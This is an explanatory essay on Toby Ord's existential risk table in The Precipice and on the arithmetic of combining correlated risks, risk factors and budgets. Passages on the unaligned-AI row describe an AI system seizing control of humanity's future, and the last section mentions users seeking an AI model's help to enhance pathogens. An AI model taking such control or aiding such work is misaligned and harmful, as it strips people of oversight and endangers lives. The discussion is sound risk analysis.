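# How Toby Ord combines AI, pandemic and nuclear risks in The Precipice

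## What Ord's 2020 estimates measure

Toby Ord is a moral philosopher who worked at Oxford University on global health and poverty before turning to threats to humanity's future. He founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity, and helped start effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reason to do as much good as possible. In *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) argues that humanity's power has outgrown its wisdom to the point where the species could destroy itself. He examines threats ranging from asteroids to artificial intelligence and estimates the chance that each will cause an existential catastrophe within 100 years. He estimates the total risk at 1 in 6.

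Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. This could happen through extinction, a worldwide collapse of civilisation from which humanity never recovered, or a dystopia with no way out. An existential risk is a risk of any of these. The definition excludes most of what people ordinarily call global disasters. The *Book Review* of *The Precipice* on the blog Slate Star Codex gives the example of an asteroid that kills half the world's population, nearly four billion people. This would not be an existential catastrophe, because the survivors could still realise humanity's potential.

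Collapse is the least precise part of the definition. In the podcast interview *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), Ord says he means a world with no civilisation anywhere, as was the case 15,000 years ago. Such a collapse is an existential catastrophe if the survivors would be more likely to die out than to rebuild civilisation. Nobody knows how likely recovery is. Ord has met people who put it at 99.9% and others who put it at 10%. He finds the low figure hard to believe, since civilisation arose independently more than five times, but he treats permanent collapse as a real possibility.

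### The table

Ord collected his estimates in Table 6.1 of the book. Michael Aird (2020), who built a public database of existential risk estimates, copied every row and total. Robert Wiblin read most of the rows aloud to Ord in the interview, and those rows match Aird's copy.

| Source of risk | Chance of existential catastrophe within 100 years | As a percentage |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0001% |
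| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% |
| Stellar explosion | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 0.0000001% |
| **Total natural risk** | **1 in 10,000** | **0.01%** |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| "Naturally" arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | 3.3% |
| Unaligned artificial intelligence | 1 in 10 | 10% |
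| Unforeseen anthropogenic risks | 1 in 30 | 3.3% |
| Other anthropogenic risks | 1 in 50 | 2% |
| **Total anthropogenic risk** | **1 in 6** | **16.7%** |
| **Total existential risk** | **1 in 6** | **16.7%** |

Ord counts natural pandemics as anthropogenic, meaning caused by humans, because modern society has changed how diseases arise and spread, for instance through air travel. "Other environmental damage" covers overpopulation, running out of critical resources and the loss of biodiversity. "Other anthropogenic risks" covers dystopian scenarios, nanotechnology, microbes brought back from other planets, aliens, and radical scientific experiments. Unforeseen risks are dangers that nobody has thought of yet, and Ord gives them the same probability as engineered pandemics.

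Ord's estimates range from 1 in a billion to 1 in 10, so a few of them determine the total, however they are combined. Fodor (2020), in *Critical Review of The Precipice*, quotes Ord's warning that the total is very sensitive to the top few risks, which are also among the least well understood.

### How to read a row

Each figure is Ord's own best guess. The book also gives scientific estimates where they exist, and these can differ considerably from the figures in his table. Astronomers put the chance of an asteroid more than 10 kilometres across hitting Earth at about 1 in 1.5 million in an average century. For the coming century they put it at a hundredth of that or less, because they have plotted the paths of the known asteroids of that size and none is on course to hit. Ord's figure is 1 in a million, but it also covers smaller asteroids and comets, and takes into account uncertainty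 about whether anyone would survive. Comets are harder to detect than asteroids, and the largest are about as likely to strike as asteroids of that size seemed before anyone tracked them.

Ord published his guesses because, as he told Wiblin and colleagues, it would have been almost irresponsible to write a whole book on these dangers and call them only "serious" or "severe". Readers could not have told whether he meant one in a million, which might still justify precautions, or something much higher. He did not expect his few pages on a given risk to compel anyone to accept his number.

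Ord dates a catastrophe to the point of no return, when humanity loses its potential, even if the deaths come later. For an asteroid, that would be the last moment at which a deflection programme or a food stockpile could still have worked. For climate change, the collapse might come centuries after that point. If warming before 2120 made a permanent collapse in 2300 unavoidable, that collapse would count in the climate row.

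Each row estimates the chance of an existential catastrophe, which includes outcomes other than extinction, but people often repeat the figures as chances of extinction. Wiblin described the table that way when reading it out, and the *Book Review* does the same with the figure for nuclear war. The distinction matters most for AI. Ord said in the interview that he was not claiming that AI was an extinction risk, because a system that had gone badly wrong might well keep humans around as the most interesting thing within its reach. People would then live on at the system's behest with their future radically curtailed, which still counts as an existential catastrophe.

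Ord's figures assume that humanity will respond to these threats. If people's efforts against them stayed about where they are, he would put the risk at about 1 in 3. He compared this business-as-usual case to Russian roulette with two bullets in the gun, and he expects humanity to remove one before pulling the trigger. He thinks near misses will prompt this response, because AI and biotechnology will mature over decades and the near misses along the way will be impossible to ignore. He prefers 1 in 6 as his main estimate because a probability ordinarily means one's best guess of what will happen, and because "business as usual" is hard to define. But he also suggested that 1 in 3 may be the better headline figure, since it is roughly the amount of risk that humanity could remove if it really tried.

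Ord's table leaves out half of the danger he sees because he expects politics and public opinion to respond to it. A reader who agrees with him about every technology but expects a weaker response would put the risk above 1 in 6.

### Where the three main rows come from

Ord's estimate for natural pandemics relies on humanity's track record. *Homo sapiens* has survived for about 2,000 centuries. If natural causes had carried a 1% risk of extinction in each century, the chance of surviving this long would be 0.99 to the power of 2,000, or about 2 in a billion. The natural risk per century must therefore be far below 1%, and Ord thinks it cannot be much above 1 in 10,000. The argument does not fit pandemics perfectly, because people now travel more but also have antibiotics and the germ theory of disease. Ord judges that the risk remains roughly the same despite these changes.

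The same argument barely limits the estimated risk from new technology. Industrial civilisation is about two centuries old, and Ord reckons that a record that short only limits the risk to about 50% per century. His estimates for unfamiliar threats are larger largely because the record is too short to show that the risks are small.

Ord puts the risk from **engineered pandemics** at 1 in 30, more than 300 times his figure for natural ones. The difference comes from intent. Evolution favours germs that spread, and killing the host helps only so far as it helps the germ spread, whereas a weapon-maker can select for killing. Ord distinguishes laboratory research that makes pathogens more dangerous in order to study them, state weapons programmes, and small groups or cults that want everyone dead. He thinks the research contributes little of the risk, because an escaped strain would still be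 fairly close to the wild type. The cults have the worst aims and the fewest resources, but techniques that once took a Nobel prize-winner can be within a student's reach a few years later, so the pool of people who could misuse them keeps growing. He guesses that individuals and small groups account for more of the 1 in 30 over the whole century than states do.

This is the hardest of the three estimates to check. Ord did not break it into factors in the interview, and he admitted to holding back "quite a lot" about the worst possibilities for fear of giving someone ideas. That is a decent reason, but it leaves outsiders little to test. Fodor points out that if about 7,000 people are enough to continue the species, a pathogen would have to cause the deaths of more than 99.9999% of humanity to end it. Ord's estimate covers more than extinction, though, so this objection has full force only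 for someone who also thinks that a collapse short of extinction would be temporary.

**Unaligned AI, 1 in 10.** Here Ord multiplied two numbers. He gave a 50% chance that people will create something more intelligent than humanity this century, and a 20% chance that, if they do, humanity will lose control of its future:

0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1

The 50% matched what Ord took to be the typical view of both AI experts and the public. The 20% has much thinner support. Humans control the planet because of their intelligence and ability to cooperate, so building something better at both puts that control in doubt, and the people trying to align AI with human values were finding the work extremely difficult. Ord said that a reasonable chance of losing control might be anywhere from 5% to 95%. Replacing his 20% with those two values changes the row to 2.5% or 47.5%.

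The estimates depend heavily on the starting point. A sceptic starts from a tiny probability and raises it only when hard evidence comes in, while Ord starts from his overall impression and then adjusts. The two methods converge when there is plenty of evidence, but there is little for AI, so their estimates still differ. According to the review of *The Precipice* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, enough scepticism could lower the total risk from 1 in 6 to 1 in 1,000. Ord replies that a sceptical starting point may be useful in science, where it guards against false positives, but that someone who wants to know what will happen should be realistic instead. Fodor counters that people have been predicting the end of the world for a very long time with a poor record, and that a realist should count this as evidence. That record seems to count against the predictors' reliability, but it is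 less informative about machines that no earlier predictor had in mind.

**Nuclear war, 1 in 1,000.** This is another product. Ord put the chance of a full-scale nuclear war within the century at 5%, and the chance that such a war would end humanity's potential at 2%:

0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001

Ord had expected a higher figure when he began his research. He changed his mind because there is no known way for all-out nuclear war to cause extinction. Fallout from every weapon in the Cold War arsenals would not have been enough. The main candidate is nuclear winter, the cold and darkness that follow when soot from burning cities reaches the upper atmosphere. The astronomer Carl Sagan thought it could cause human extinction, but the scientists who study it now do not suggest this, and when asked, they say they cannot see how it would happen. For example, people in New Zealand and south-east Australia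 could fish from the coast, and New Zealand is not a big target for nuclear weapons.

The remaining 2% mostly accounts for what the models may have missed. Nuclear weapons had existed for 38 years before anyone proposed nuclear winter, so there could be other effects not yet discovered, and a future arms race could produce ten or a hundred times as many warheads. Ord's risk estimate for AI is a hundred times higher than for nuclear war because he thinks superhuman AI is ten times as likely to arrive as a full-scale nuclear war is to occur, and ten times as likely to end humanity's potential if it does.

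### Two criticisms from Michael Aird

Ord wrote in the table's caption that each estimate "could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower", which means roughly 3% to 30% for AI and 0.03% to 0.3% for nuclear war. Aird (2020), in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, welcomed the table but doubted that anyone could know these risks that precisely. He reacted with "Only a factor of 3?!" and argued that even the order of magnitude may still be uncertain after years of research. The error could also be lopsided, since an estimate of 10% could be a hundred times too high but not a hundred times too low.

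Ord's caveats partly address this. He asked readers not to take the numbers as completely objective or precise, and said they were meant to show the right order of magnitude. One commenter on Aird's post worked out that rounding to the nearest power of ten already allows an error of about a factor of 3.16 either way, which would make the "factor of 3" another way of saying "right order of magnitude". That reading fits an estimate like 1 in 1,000 better than 1 in 30 or 1 in 50, where Ord was evidently being more precise. He also told Wiblin and colleagues that his AI figure is the average of a broad range, that a little evidence could change it a lot, and that 2% would not be very different from his own 10%. Those remarks fit Aird's view better than the caption. The factor of 3 is best read as an error that would not surprise Ord, though larger errors are possible.

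Aird also complains that it is unclear which catastrophes the "unaligned AI" row includes. Ord mostly discusses a takeover, in which an AI system seizes control of the future. He also mentions people gradually handing over power to AI systems, and people deliberately misusing very powerful ones, but he calls these "other threats" and doesn't give them numbers. Aird adds cases such as a system that tries to do what its operators want but makes a catastrophic mistake, or one that destabilises nuclear strategy as a by-product of its normal work.

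The 1 in 10 might cover all of these AI dangers, or only some of them, with the rest too small to matter, though Aird finds that odd because the table includes a risk of 1 in a billion. He worries that the other AI dangers are substantial and Ord did not estimate them, in which case the total risk from AI is higher than 1 in 10. Ord's multiplication in the interview does not settle which reading is right. "Losing control of the future" plainly fits a takeover and fits a gradual slide nearly as well, but if a dictator used an obedient AI to rule forever, a human would still be in control. That outcome could equally belong under "other anthropogenic risks", where Ord put dystopias, so a reader adding up the rows cannot be sure whether he counted it once, twice or not at all.

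## Adding separate risks into one total

Ord's rows sum to about 19%, but he puts the total risk at 1 in 6, or 16.7%. A total below the sum isn't necessarily a mistake, because adding probabilities can count the same future twice. If an engineered pandemic and an AI takeover would both strike in one possible future, that future contributes to both rows, though humanity can lose its potential there only once. The rule for the chance that at least one of two events happens therefore subtracts the overlap:

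P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

Suppose risk A has a 10% chance of occurring and risk B has a 20% chance. Out of 100 equally likely futures, A occurs in 10 and B in 20. If they never occur in the same future, at least one occurs in 30 futures, so the total risk is 30%. If they are independent, meaning that learning whether B occurs doesn't change the chance of A, then A occurs in a tenth of B's 20 futures. That is an overlap of 2 futures, so the total is 28%. If A occurs only in futures where B does too, A adds nothing and the total is 20%.

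With a longer list of independent risks, it is quicker to multiply the chances of escaping each one and subtract the result from 1. In this example, that gives 1 − (0.9 × 0.8) = 0.28, the same 28%. Whether or not the risks are independent, the total can never exceed their sum or fall below the largest of them.

In chapter 6 of *The Precipice*, Ord expects "some positive correlation between most pairs of risks", meaning that they tend to be high in the same possible futures. He expects this because risks have common causes and common solutions. For example, a world that learned to govern dangerous technology well would probably be safer from both engineered pandemics and AI. *Open questions in chapter 6 of The Precipice*, a set of notes on the chapter, singles out Ord's line about correlation for scrutiny.

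Probably nobody can estimate such correlations reliably, because there is no record of past civilisations in which to count how often the two dangers struck together. Ord advises starting with the assumption that the risks are independent, then testing what happens if they are perfectly correlated or perfectly anticorrelated. If a conclusion holds in all three cases, the true correlation doesn't matter to it.

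Some pairs may well be anticorrelated, meaning that one risk tends to be high in the futures where the other is low. The timing of AI is a plausible example. A long delay to superhuman AI would lower the AI risk within Ord's 100 years. But if well-aligned AI would have protected humanity from pandemics and war, the delay would also leave people exposed to those threats for longer. (If AI would mainly put better weapons into more hands, a delay would lower both risks, and the correlation would be positive after all.)

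### The totals from Ord's table

| Risks combined | Simple addition | Independent | Fully nested |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 10% risk and a 20% risk | 30% | 28% | 20% |
| AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war | 13.4% | 13.1% | 10% |
| All of Ord's rows | 19.0% | 17.8% | 10% |

"Fully nested" means that the less likely catastrophes happen only in futures where the most likely one does. The last line uses Ord's eight anthropogenic rows and his single figure for all natural risks.

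Even with no overlap, the risks from AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war add up to only 13.4%, which is less than 1 in 6. Nearly all of that comes from AI and engineered pandemics, since nuclear war contributes only 0.1 percentage points. Most of the remainder comes from two categories that get much less attention, "unforeseen" risks at 1 in 30 and "other" anthropogenic risks at 1 in 50. Together they add 5.3 percentage points, more than a quarter of the sum of all the risks. Climate change, other environmental damage, natural pandemics and all the natural risks together add about 0.2 points.

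Aird, in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, was surprised at how high Ord put these two catch-all rows relative to the others. The "other" row covers only five kinds of danger, so they average 0.4% each, four times Ord's figure for nuclear war. Ord must therefore rate at least one of them well above nuclear war, but the table doesn't show which. Someone who accepts Ord's figures for AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war but has no opinion on nanotechnology or unknown dangers has grounds for a total risk of about 1 in 7.5, not Ord's 1 in 6.

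Combining every row as if the risks were independent gives 17.8%, which is 1.2 percentage points above Ord's total. Rounding is enough to explain the gap, since a 17.8% chance is 1 in 5.6, which rounds to 1 in 6. The rows are approximate too. If Ord's private estimate for AI were 8.7% and he rounded it to 1 in 10, independence would give almost exactly 1 in 6. So the total is compatible with the positive correlation he expects, but it doesn't show how strong he thinks that correlation is.

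Simple addition gives 1 in 5.3, which rounds to 1 in 5 and so seems to rule addition out. The rows should add exactly, however, if each one means "this source destroys humanity's potential first". Only one source can be first, so the outcomes exclude one another and there is no overlap to subtract. Fodor appears to read the table this way in *Critical Review of The Precipice*, where he attributes about ten percentage points of the roughly 17% total to AI.

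Ord's definition somewhat favours that reading. Humanity can permanently lose its potential only once, so "the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe" most naturally means the chance that AI does so before anything else does. But someone estimating the danger from AI would probably consider AI by itself, without deducting the futures in which a pandemic had already destroyed humanity's potential. Their estimate would be the chance that AI would destroy that potential if nothing else did so first, and estimates of this kind can overlap.

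The choice makes little difference to Ord's figures. Suppose the AI risk would be 10% if there were no other threats, and that all the risks are independent and steady over the century. An AI catastrophe would then come first in about 9.6% of futures. Ord's estimates have a factor-of-3 margin of error, so a difference of 0.4 points is far too small to show which kind of estimate he was making.

### What a common cause does to the total

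A worked example shows why even strong correlation has so little effect. Suppose global cooperation over the century is equally likely to be good or bad, and bad cooperation makes both AI and engineered pandemics nine times as dangerous. The numbers below are invented, but they average out to Ord's estimates for the two risks. Within each column, the two risks are independent.

| | Good cooperation | Bad cooperation | Average |
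|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2% | 18% | 10% |
| Engineered pandemics | 0.67% | 6% | 3.3% |
| At least one of the two | 2.7% | 22.9% | 12.8% |

If the two risks were independent overall, the total would be 13.0%. The common cause lowers it to 12.8%.

The correlation in this example is fairly strong. Nine in ten futures with a pandemic catastrophe also have bad cooperation, so AI risk among them averages 16.4% instead of 10%. But correlation changes the total only through the overlap, the chance that both catastrophes happen, and this is small when each risk is small. The overlap rises from 0.33% under independence to 0.55% with the common cause, so the total falls by only 0.2 percentage points.

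Anticorrelation has an equally small effect. If the high AI risk came with the low pandemic risk and vice versa, the total would be 13.2%. Including the other risks in Ord's table also makes little difference. If every risk depended on cooperation and was nine times as high in the bad case as in the good one, the total would fall from 17.8% to 17.2%, still slightly above his 16.7%.

*Beyond Simple Existential Risk*, an essay on how threats interact, objects that *The Precipice* treats risks as nearly independent hazards and measures what each contributes. Independence is a good approximation for risks of this size, so the objection matters little for the arithmetic. It matters more for the individual estimates, which the calculation above holds fixed while changing only how much the risks overlap. If one disaster makes another more likely, and Ord didn't take that into account when he estimated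 the second, then his second estimate is too low, and adjusting for overlap won't correct it.

The 12.8% total in this example is an average across two very different worlds, one where the risk is under 3% and one where it is nearly 23%. Finding out which one we live in would therefore matter far more than getting the correlation right.

### The value of removing one risk

Overlap matters more when the question is what to do. In Appendix D of the book, Ord considers how much the total would fall if humanity removed one risk entirely. With two independent risks, r1 and r2, the total is r1 + r2 − r1r2. Removing the first leaves r2, so the total falls by

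r1 − r1r2 = r1(1 − r2)

The factor (1 − r2) appears because removing the first risk helps only in futures where the second would not have destroyed humanity's potential anyway.

With Ord's figures, removing AI risk lowers the total by 0.1 × (1 − 0.0333), or 9.7 percentage points. Removing the risk from engineered pandemics lowers it by 0.0333 × (1 − 0.1), or 3.0 points. AI risk is three times as large, but removing it lowers the total by 3.2 times as much. This is because each risk is multiplied by the chance that the other catastrophe doesn't happen, and the larger AI risk reduces the pandemic figure by a greater proportion. Adding more independent risks doesn't change the 3.2 ratio, because they reduce both values by the same proportion.

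The gap between 3 and 3.2 hardly matters, but it widens quickly as the risks grow. Suppose the two risks were 90% and 30%. Removing the larger would lower the total by 63 percentage points, while removing the smaller would lower it by only 3. The larger risk is still three times the smaller, but removing it now lowers the total by 21 times as much, so there is little point in removing the smaller risk while the larger one remains.

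Correlation changes these values too. In the cooperation example, removing AI risk lowers the total by 9.5 points and removing pandemic risk lowers it by 2.8, a ratio of 3.4. If pandemics struck only in futures that AI would have ruined anyway, removing them would not lower the total at all. That extreme case is implausible, but it shows that correlation matters more to someone choosing what to work on than to someone who only wants the total.

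### Dividing a budget between risks

Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025), in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, tested whether people grasp this multiplicative logic. They asked participants to imagine running an organisation that works to reduce existential risk and dividing $100 million among three independent threats to minimise the chance that any of them happened. Participants saw how likely each disaster was and how far that chance would fall if they spent the whole budget on it. Each dollar spent on a threat reduced its probability by the same amount. In total, 2,072 people in the United States finished the task and passed an attention check.

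The best strategy depends on one ratio for each threat, the chance of surviving it divided by the amount the full budget would add to that chance. Money should go first to the threat with the lowest ratio. Spending on a threat raises its ratio, and if that ratio reaches the next lowest, further money should be split equally between the two threats. A threat therefore deserves more money if it is cheap to reduce and, less obviously, if humanity is less likely to survive it. Elga and his co-authors give the example of two catastrophes with survival chances of 4% and 40%. Raising the 4% to 9% makes overall survival 3.6%, while raising the 40% to 80% makes it only 3.2%.

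Participants spread their money too evenly. They mostly favoured threats that were cheap to reduce, as they should, but responded far too little to low chances of survival. In a second experiment, Elga and colleagues described the same choices in terms of survival instead of disaster, and also told one group the factor by which the full budget would multiply each survival chance. Neither change improved the allocations, and 59% of the people shown the multiplying factors failed the attention check, compared with about a third in the other groups. They suggest showing decision-makers complete budgets, each labelled with its effect on the overall risk, so decision-makers don't have to compare the threats one at a time.

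It is unclear how much this matters for Ord's risks. Survival chances in the experiment could be anywhere between 1% and 99%, and the paper's illustrated example has disasters with probabilities of 98%, 91% and 57%, which leave less than a 0.1% chance of surviving all three. When Elga presented the study on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter replied that real risks are nothing like this. The commenter argued that if each risk is at most 10%, the combined benefit of reducing them is very nearly the sum of the separate benefits, and a planner can just buy the largest reduction per dollar.

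Elga agreed that the difference is modest at that level, and noted that Ord says much the same in Appendix D about risks close to zero. He calculated that if humanity has a 90% chance of surviving one risk and a 99% chance of surviving another, a small improvement in the first chance is worth 10% more than an equal improvement in the second. If the first chance is 80%, it is worth about 24% more. The same calculation with Ord's estimates makes a one-percentage-point cut in AI risk worth about 7% more than an equal cut in the risk from engineered pandemics.

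The participants' mistake would therefore make little difference under Ord's estimates. Suppose a budget could reduce either AI risk or pandemic risk by three percentage points, with every dollar equally effective. Spending it all on AI is the best plan and gives an 89.9% chance of surviving both risks, compared with 89.8% for an even split. Uncertainty about what the money would achieve matters far more than this difference, and so does the assumption that every dollar achieves as much as the last. Elga and colleagues call that assumption unrealistic in most situations, and dropping it generally strengthens the case for spreading the money.

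Economists have found a related problem with disasters that humanity survives. Martin and Pindyck (2014), in *Averting Catastrophes*, model events such as a nuclear terrorist attack or a severe pandemic as permanent cuts in consumption, and ask what share of its consumption society would give up to avoid each. They conclude that nobody can value averting one catastrophe in isolation. In one example, each of three catastrophes is worth averting by itself, and averting the first has by far the largest benefit relative to its cost. Yet the best policy is to avert only the second and third. Averting catastrophes this large takes so much of society's consumption that paying to avert some changes whether the others are worth averting.

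In this model, other background dangers usually make averting a given catastrophe more valuable, whereas in Ord's formula they make it less valuable. This is because Martin and Pindyck's catastrophes leave survivors, and people who expect to be poorer value what they would still have more highly, so they will pay more to protect it. An existential catastrophe, by contrast, leaves no potential for a second one to destroy. The two approaches agree when the numbers are small. Martin and Pindyck find that when the projects are few and small relative to the economy, society should follow the ordinary rule and avert every catastrophe for which the benefit of doing so exceeds the cost.

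## Risk factors that raise several risks at once

War between powerful countries has no row of its own in Ord's table, though it could make several of the rows worse. To measure such things, Ord divides the total a second way. He picks some condition of the world, imagines the coming century without it, and estimates how far the total risk would fall:

contribution of a factor = P(catastrophe as things stand) − P(catastrophe with the factor removed)

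A risk factor is a condition that raises total existential risk, whether or not it could cause an existential catastrophe itself. *Open questions in chapter 6 of The Precipice* quotes passages that give economic stagnation, environmental collapse and a breakdown of the international order as examples. Ord thinks even the threat of such things may count, because it can create discord or panic. A disaster that humanity survives can also be a risk factor if it leaves the survivors more vulnerable to the next one.

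A security factor lowers total existential risk, and its value is the amount by which the risk would rise without it. Ord's examples include peace between great powers and strong institutions for avoiding existential risk, and he thinks education and prosperity probably qualify too. He told Wiblin and colleagues that the concept is dangerous because almost any good cause lowers existential risk a little. People could therefore use it to justify whatever they already wanted to work on, and neglect narrower problems where they would achieve more.

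Risk factors can be compared with the rows of Ord's risk table because both are measured in percentage points of total risk. They can't be added to the rows, because a factor raises total risk by raising the risks listed there. If war makes an AI catastrophe more likely, for example, the AI row already includes that extra risk.

The contributions of different risk factors can't be added together either. Suppose two percentage points of risk come from futures with both a great-power war and an economic collapse, where neither would have been fatal alone. Removing either factor lowers the total risk by two points, so their contributions sum to four, but removing both still lowers it by only two. The sum can also be too low. If either factor alone would have been fatal in those futures, removing just one doesn't lower the risk, so each contribution is zero even though removing both would lower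 the risk by two points.

### Great-power war

Ord's main example is war between the world's most powerful countries. He guesses that about a tenth of the existential risk would disappear without it:

1/6 × 1/10 = 1/60, or about 1.7 percentage points

The 1.7 points are 17 times Ord's figure for nuclear war and more than 160 times his figure for all natural risks together. Nuclear war accounts for only 0.1 points, so nearly all of the 1.7 must come from other risks in his table. Ord reasons that countries without the prospect of war would cooperate more and build fewer weapons. He uses the comparison to argue that someone easing tension between China and the United States may do more to reduce existential risk than someone tracking asteroids.

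Ord describes removing the risk of great-power war in two ways, which can give different answers. In the book he asks how much risk would disappear if you *knew* the great powers would not fight. In the interview he imagines pressing a button that guarantees they won't. In the earlier example, AI and engineered pandemics carry a combined risk of 2.7% under good cooperation and 22.9% under bad. Suppose war adds nothing to that risk, but has a 40% chance of happening when cooperation is bad and never happens when it is good. Learning that there will be no war makes good cooperation more likely, so the estimated risk falls from 12.8% to 10.3%. Pressing the button would leave the risk at 12.8%, because preventing war would not improve cooperation. Anyone deciding what to work on needs to know how much risk the button would remove, and a guess prompted by the book's wording may be too high.

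In *Modelling Great Power conflict as an existential risk factor*, Stephen Clare, posting as poppinfresh (2022), tried to estimate the existential risk from great-power war by breaking it into parts. He considered the United States, China, India and Russia, and spoke to about 20 experts. He puts the chance of a serious direct conflict between great powers by 2100 at about 35%, and the chance of a war deadlier than the Second World War at about 10%. He estimates a 1% to 2% chance that great-power war leads to an existential catastrophe by 2100.

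Most of the ways this could happen contribute very little in his model. To impose a permanent totalitarian order, a victor would first have to take over the world (1%, given a war) and then make its rule impossible to undo (another 1%), a combined chance of 1 in 10,000. He gives similar odds that a second disaster finishes off a world weakened by war. Nuclear war contributes little because a large exchange might have only a 5% chance of causing a severe nuclear winter, which would still have to end civilisation for good.

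More than 99% of Clare's total comes from weapons that don't exist yet. He thinks it more likely than not that someone will invent weapons powerful enough to transform war. If there is no great-power war, he gives a 5–30% chance that someone uses them, and a 0.1–15% chance that their use causes an existential catastrophe. If there is a war, he raises the chance of use to 30–70% and the chance that use causes a catastrophe to 0.5–25%.

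Clare's result matches Ord's less closely than Clare says, because some of the risk from new weapons would remain without a war. This example uses a 60% chance of invention and takes the chances of use and catastrophe from within Clare's ranges. In peacetime, a 15% chance of use and a 4% chance that use causes a catastrophe give a risk of 0.36%. In wartime, chances of 50% and 7% give a risk of 2.1%. With a 35% chance of war, the average risk is 0.97%. Abolishing war would still leave the 0.36%, so by Ord's measure war contributes only about 0.6 percentage points.

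Clare also leaves out the effect Ord stresses most, the harm that tension does without any fighting. Clare was too unsure of its size to model it, and was unsure even whether it raises or lowers risk overall. Rivalry makes treaties harder to reach, but it could also speed up defensive technology, and countries that follow different policies are less likely to all make the same mistake. Ord and Clare therefore reach similar estimates by partly different reasoning, and neither estimate confirms the other. Clare expects some of his inputs to change by a factor of ten with more research. He also reports that several of the academics he consulted "kind of hated" the model because it leaves out feedback between weapons and tension.

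### Climate change and double catastrophes

Ord puts climate change at 0.1% as a direct existential risk. He guesses that its effect as a risk factor is between 0.1% and 1%, smaller than that of great-power war. He thinks of it mainly as a stressor, which strains relations between countries and uses up money, attention and goodwill that could have gone to reducing other dangers.

Ord doubts that double catastrophes add much risk, though some people worry more about them. In these, climate change and, say, a pandemic together do damage that neither could do alone. If two independent disasters each have a 1 in 100 chance of happening this century, the chance of both is 1 in 10,000. The second would also have to strike before humanity recovered from the first. If recovery takes ten years, that would happen in only about a fifth of those cases, which lowers the chance to roughly 1 in 50,000.

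Ord applies similar reasoning to a disaster that makes another more likely. Suppose there is a 1 in 20 chance of extreme climate change, and that it would make an existential natural pandemic ten times as likely. Ord puts the risk from natural pandemics at 0.01%, so it would rise to only 0.1%, an increase of 0.09 percentage points. Multiplying that increase by the 1 in 20 chance gives an extra risk of less than 0.005 percentage points.

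A much smaller proportional increase in the larger risks has a far greater effect on the total. Ord suggested that the stress from even a middling amount of climate change might raise the risks from AI and engineered pandemics by a tenth, compared with a world that didn't have to worry about it. His figures already describe a world with climate change, so the effect of this stress is the amount by which the total would fall without it. AI would fall from 10% to 9.1% and engineered pandemics from 3.3% to 3.0%, lowering the total by about 1.2 percentage points. That is about 250 times the effect of the tenfold increase in natural pandemics. It is also slightly above the top of Ord's own range for climate change, though he was only sketching combinations of numbers and said he would welcome a more robust discussion.

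### The case against separate hazards

Ord acknowledged in the interview that researchers at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge consider climate change a much bigger existential risk than he does, largely because of its indirect effects. Gideon Futerman draws on their work in his 2022 talk *Beyond Simple Existential Risk*, where he argues that Ord and others look for the hazard that kills people and pay too little attention to what makes people vulnerable. For someone with a peanut allergy, the peanut is the hazard, the allergy is the vulnerability, and being in the same room as the peanut is the exposure. Removing any of the three would keep the person safe.

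One of Futerman's examples is a pandemic that can spread only through international trade. Governments cut transport to stop it after climate change has already damaged harvests, and the combination causes famines and collapse. This scenario is hard to place in a single row of Ord's table. Futerman also cites *Climate Endgame*, a 2022 paper by Luke Kemp of the Cambridge centre and others, which explores how failures of food, water and the economy could reinforce one another until the whole system fails. The 2008 financial crisis began much smaller and spread in this way.

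This is a good reply to the 1 in 10,000 calculation, which assumes that both disasters are rare and that neither causes the other. Suppose instead that climate change has a 20% chance of setting off a worldwide breakdown, and that such a breakdown has a 5% chance of being permanent. The risk is then one percentage point, and it doesn't require two rare disasters to coincide. But if only 1 breakdown in 1,000 is permanent, the risk is 0.02 points. The estimate depends heavily on how likely civilisation is to recover, and Ord has heard guesses of that chance from 10% to 99.9%. Futerman offers no probabilities for his cascades, and he thinks the system is too complex to forecast them, so his argument is a reason to distrust the table but not a source of better numbers. Some of the missing risk may already be in Ord's 1 in 30 for unforeseen dangers, as Futerman recognises.

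In the comments on the talk, Futerman argued that someone who says climate change will not contribute to an existential catastrophe needs stronger evidence than someone who says it plausibly could. This seems reasonable for deciding whether to investigate a danger, but it doesn't help much with estimating a probability, where too high a number is as much of a mistake as too low a number. John Halstead, who wrote a long report on climate change and existential risk, replied that adding up the known damage from climate change gives a loss of about 1% to 5% of world income compared with a world without it, which is far from collapse.

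Interactions between risks can also reduce harm. Futerman studies solar geoengineering, which would cool the Earth by reflecting sunlight. If a nuclear war interrupted it, temperatures would rebound quickly, but soot from the war would cool the planet at the same time. He thinks the two effects would probably offset each other slightly.

Ord, commenting on the talk, agreed that the field needs both approaches, but said he adds complexity to a model only to fix a glaring fault, and is happy to wait for complex models to produce important results. Haydn Belfield, also of the Cambridge centre, gave an example of such a result. Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson studied how well island nations would survive various disasters, and found that New Zealand grows plenty of food but moves it by road, and had closed its only oil refinery. A list of hazards might never have revealed that weakness. The finding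 gives a government something specific to fix, whichever disaster comes, though it doesn't measurably change anyone's estimate of the total risk.

### AI as a factor in pandemics and nuclear war

AI has the highest risk estimate in Ord's table, and it may also be a risk factor for the others. In his 2024 talk *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord warned that language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, could make it easier for people to learn how to engineer and release new pathogens. He didn't consider this a new kind of risk, because biological techniques were already spreading to less skilled people, but he thought language models were speeding up that spread. *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (Kaelber, 2026) reports that the AI company Anthropic disclosed five cases of users who hid their countries while asking its model Claude to help enhance pathogens or toxins.

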